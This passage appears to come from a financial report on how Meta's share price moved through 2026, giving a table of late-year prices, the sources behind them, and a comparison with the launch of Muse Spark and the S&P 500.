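| 9 November | $641 | JPMorgan adds Meta to a list of preferred shares |
| 30 November | $631 | Average price in an executive's planned sale |

The August figure is derived from an Advisor Perspectives report that the shares had risen 20 percent from their low by 9 September. The report attributed part of the recovery to the settlement of lawsuits over social media, so AI products don't account for all of it. The 6 and 9 November prices come from *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Up 5.1%* (Lincoln, 2026), and the last price comes from *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (InsiderPost, 2026).

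At about $631, Meta's shares were 3 percent above their close on the day Muse Spark came out and 4 percent below their price at the start of the year. By 9 September, they were roughly flat for 2026, while the S&P 500 had gained 12 percent.
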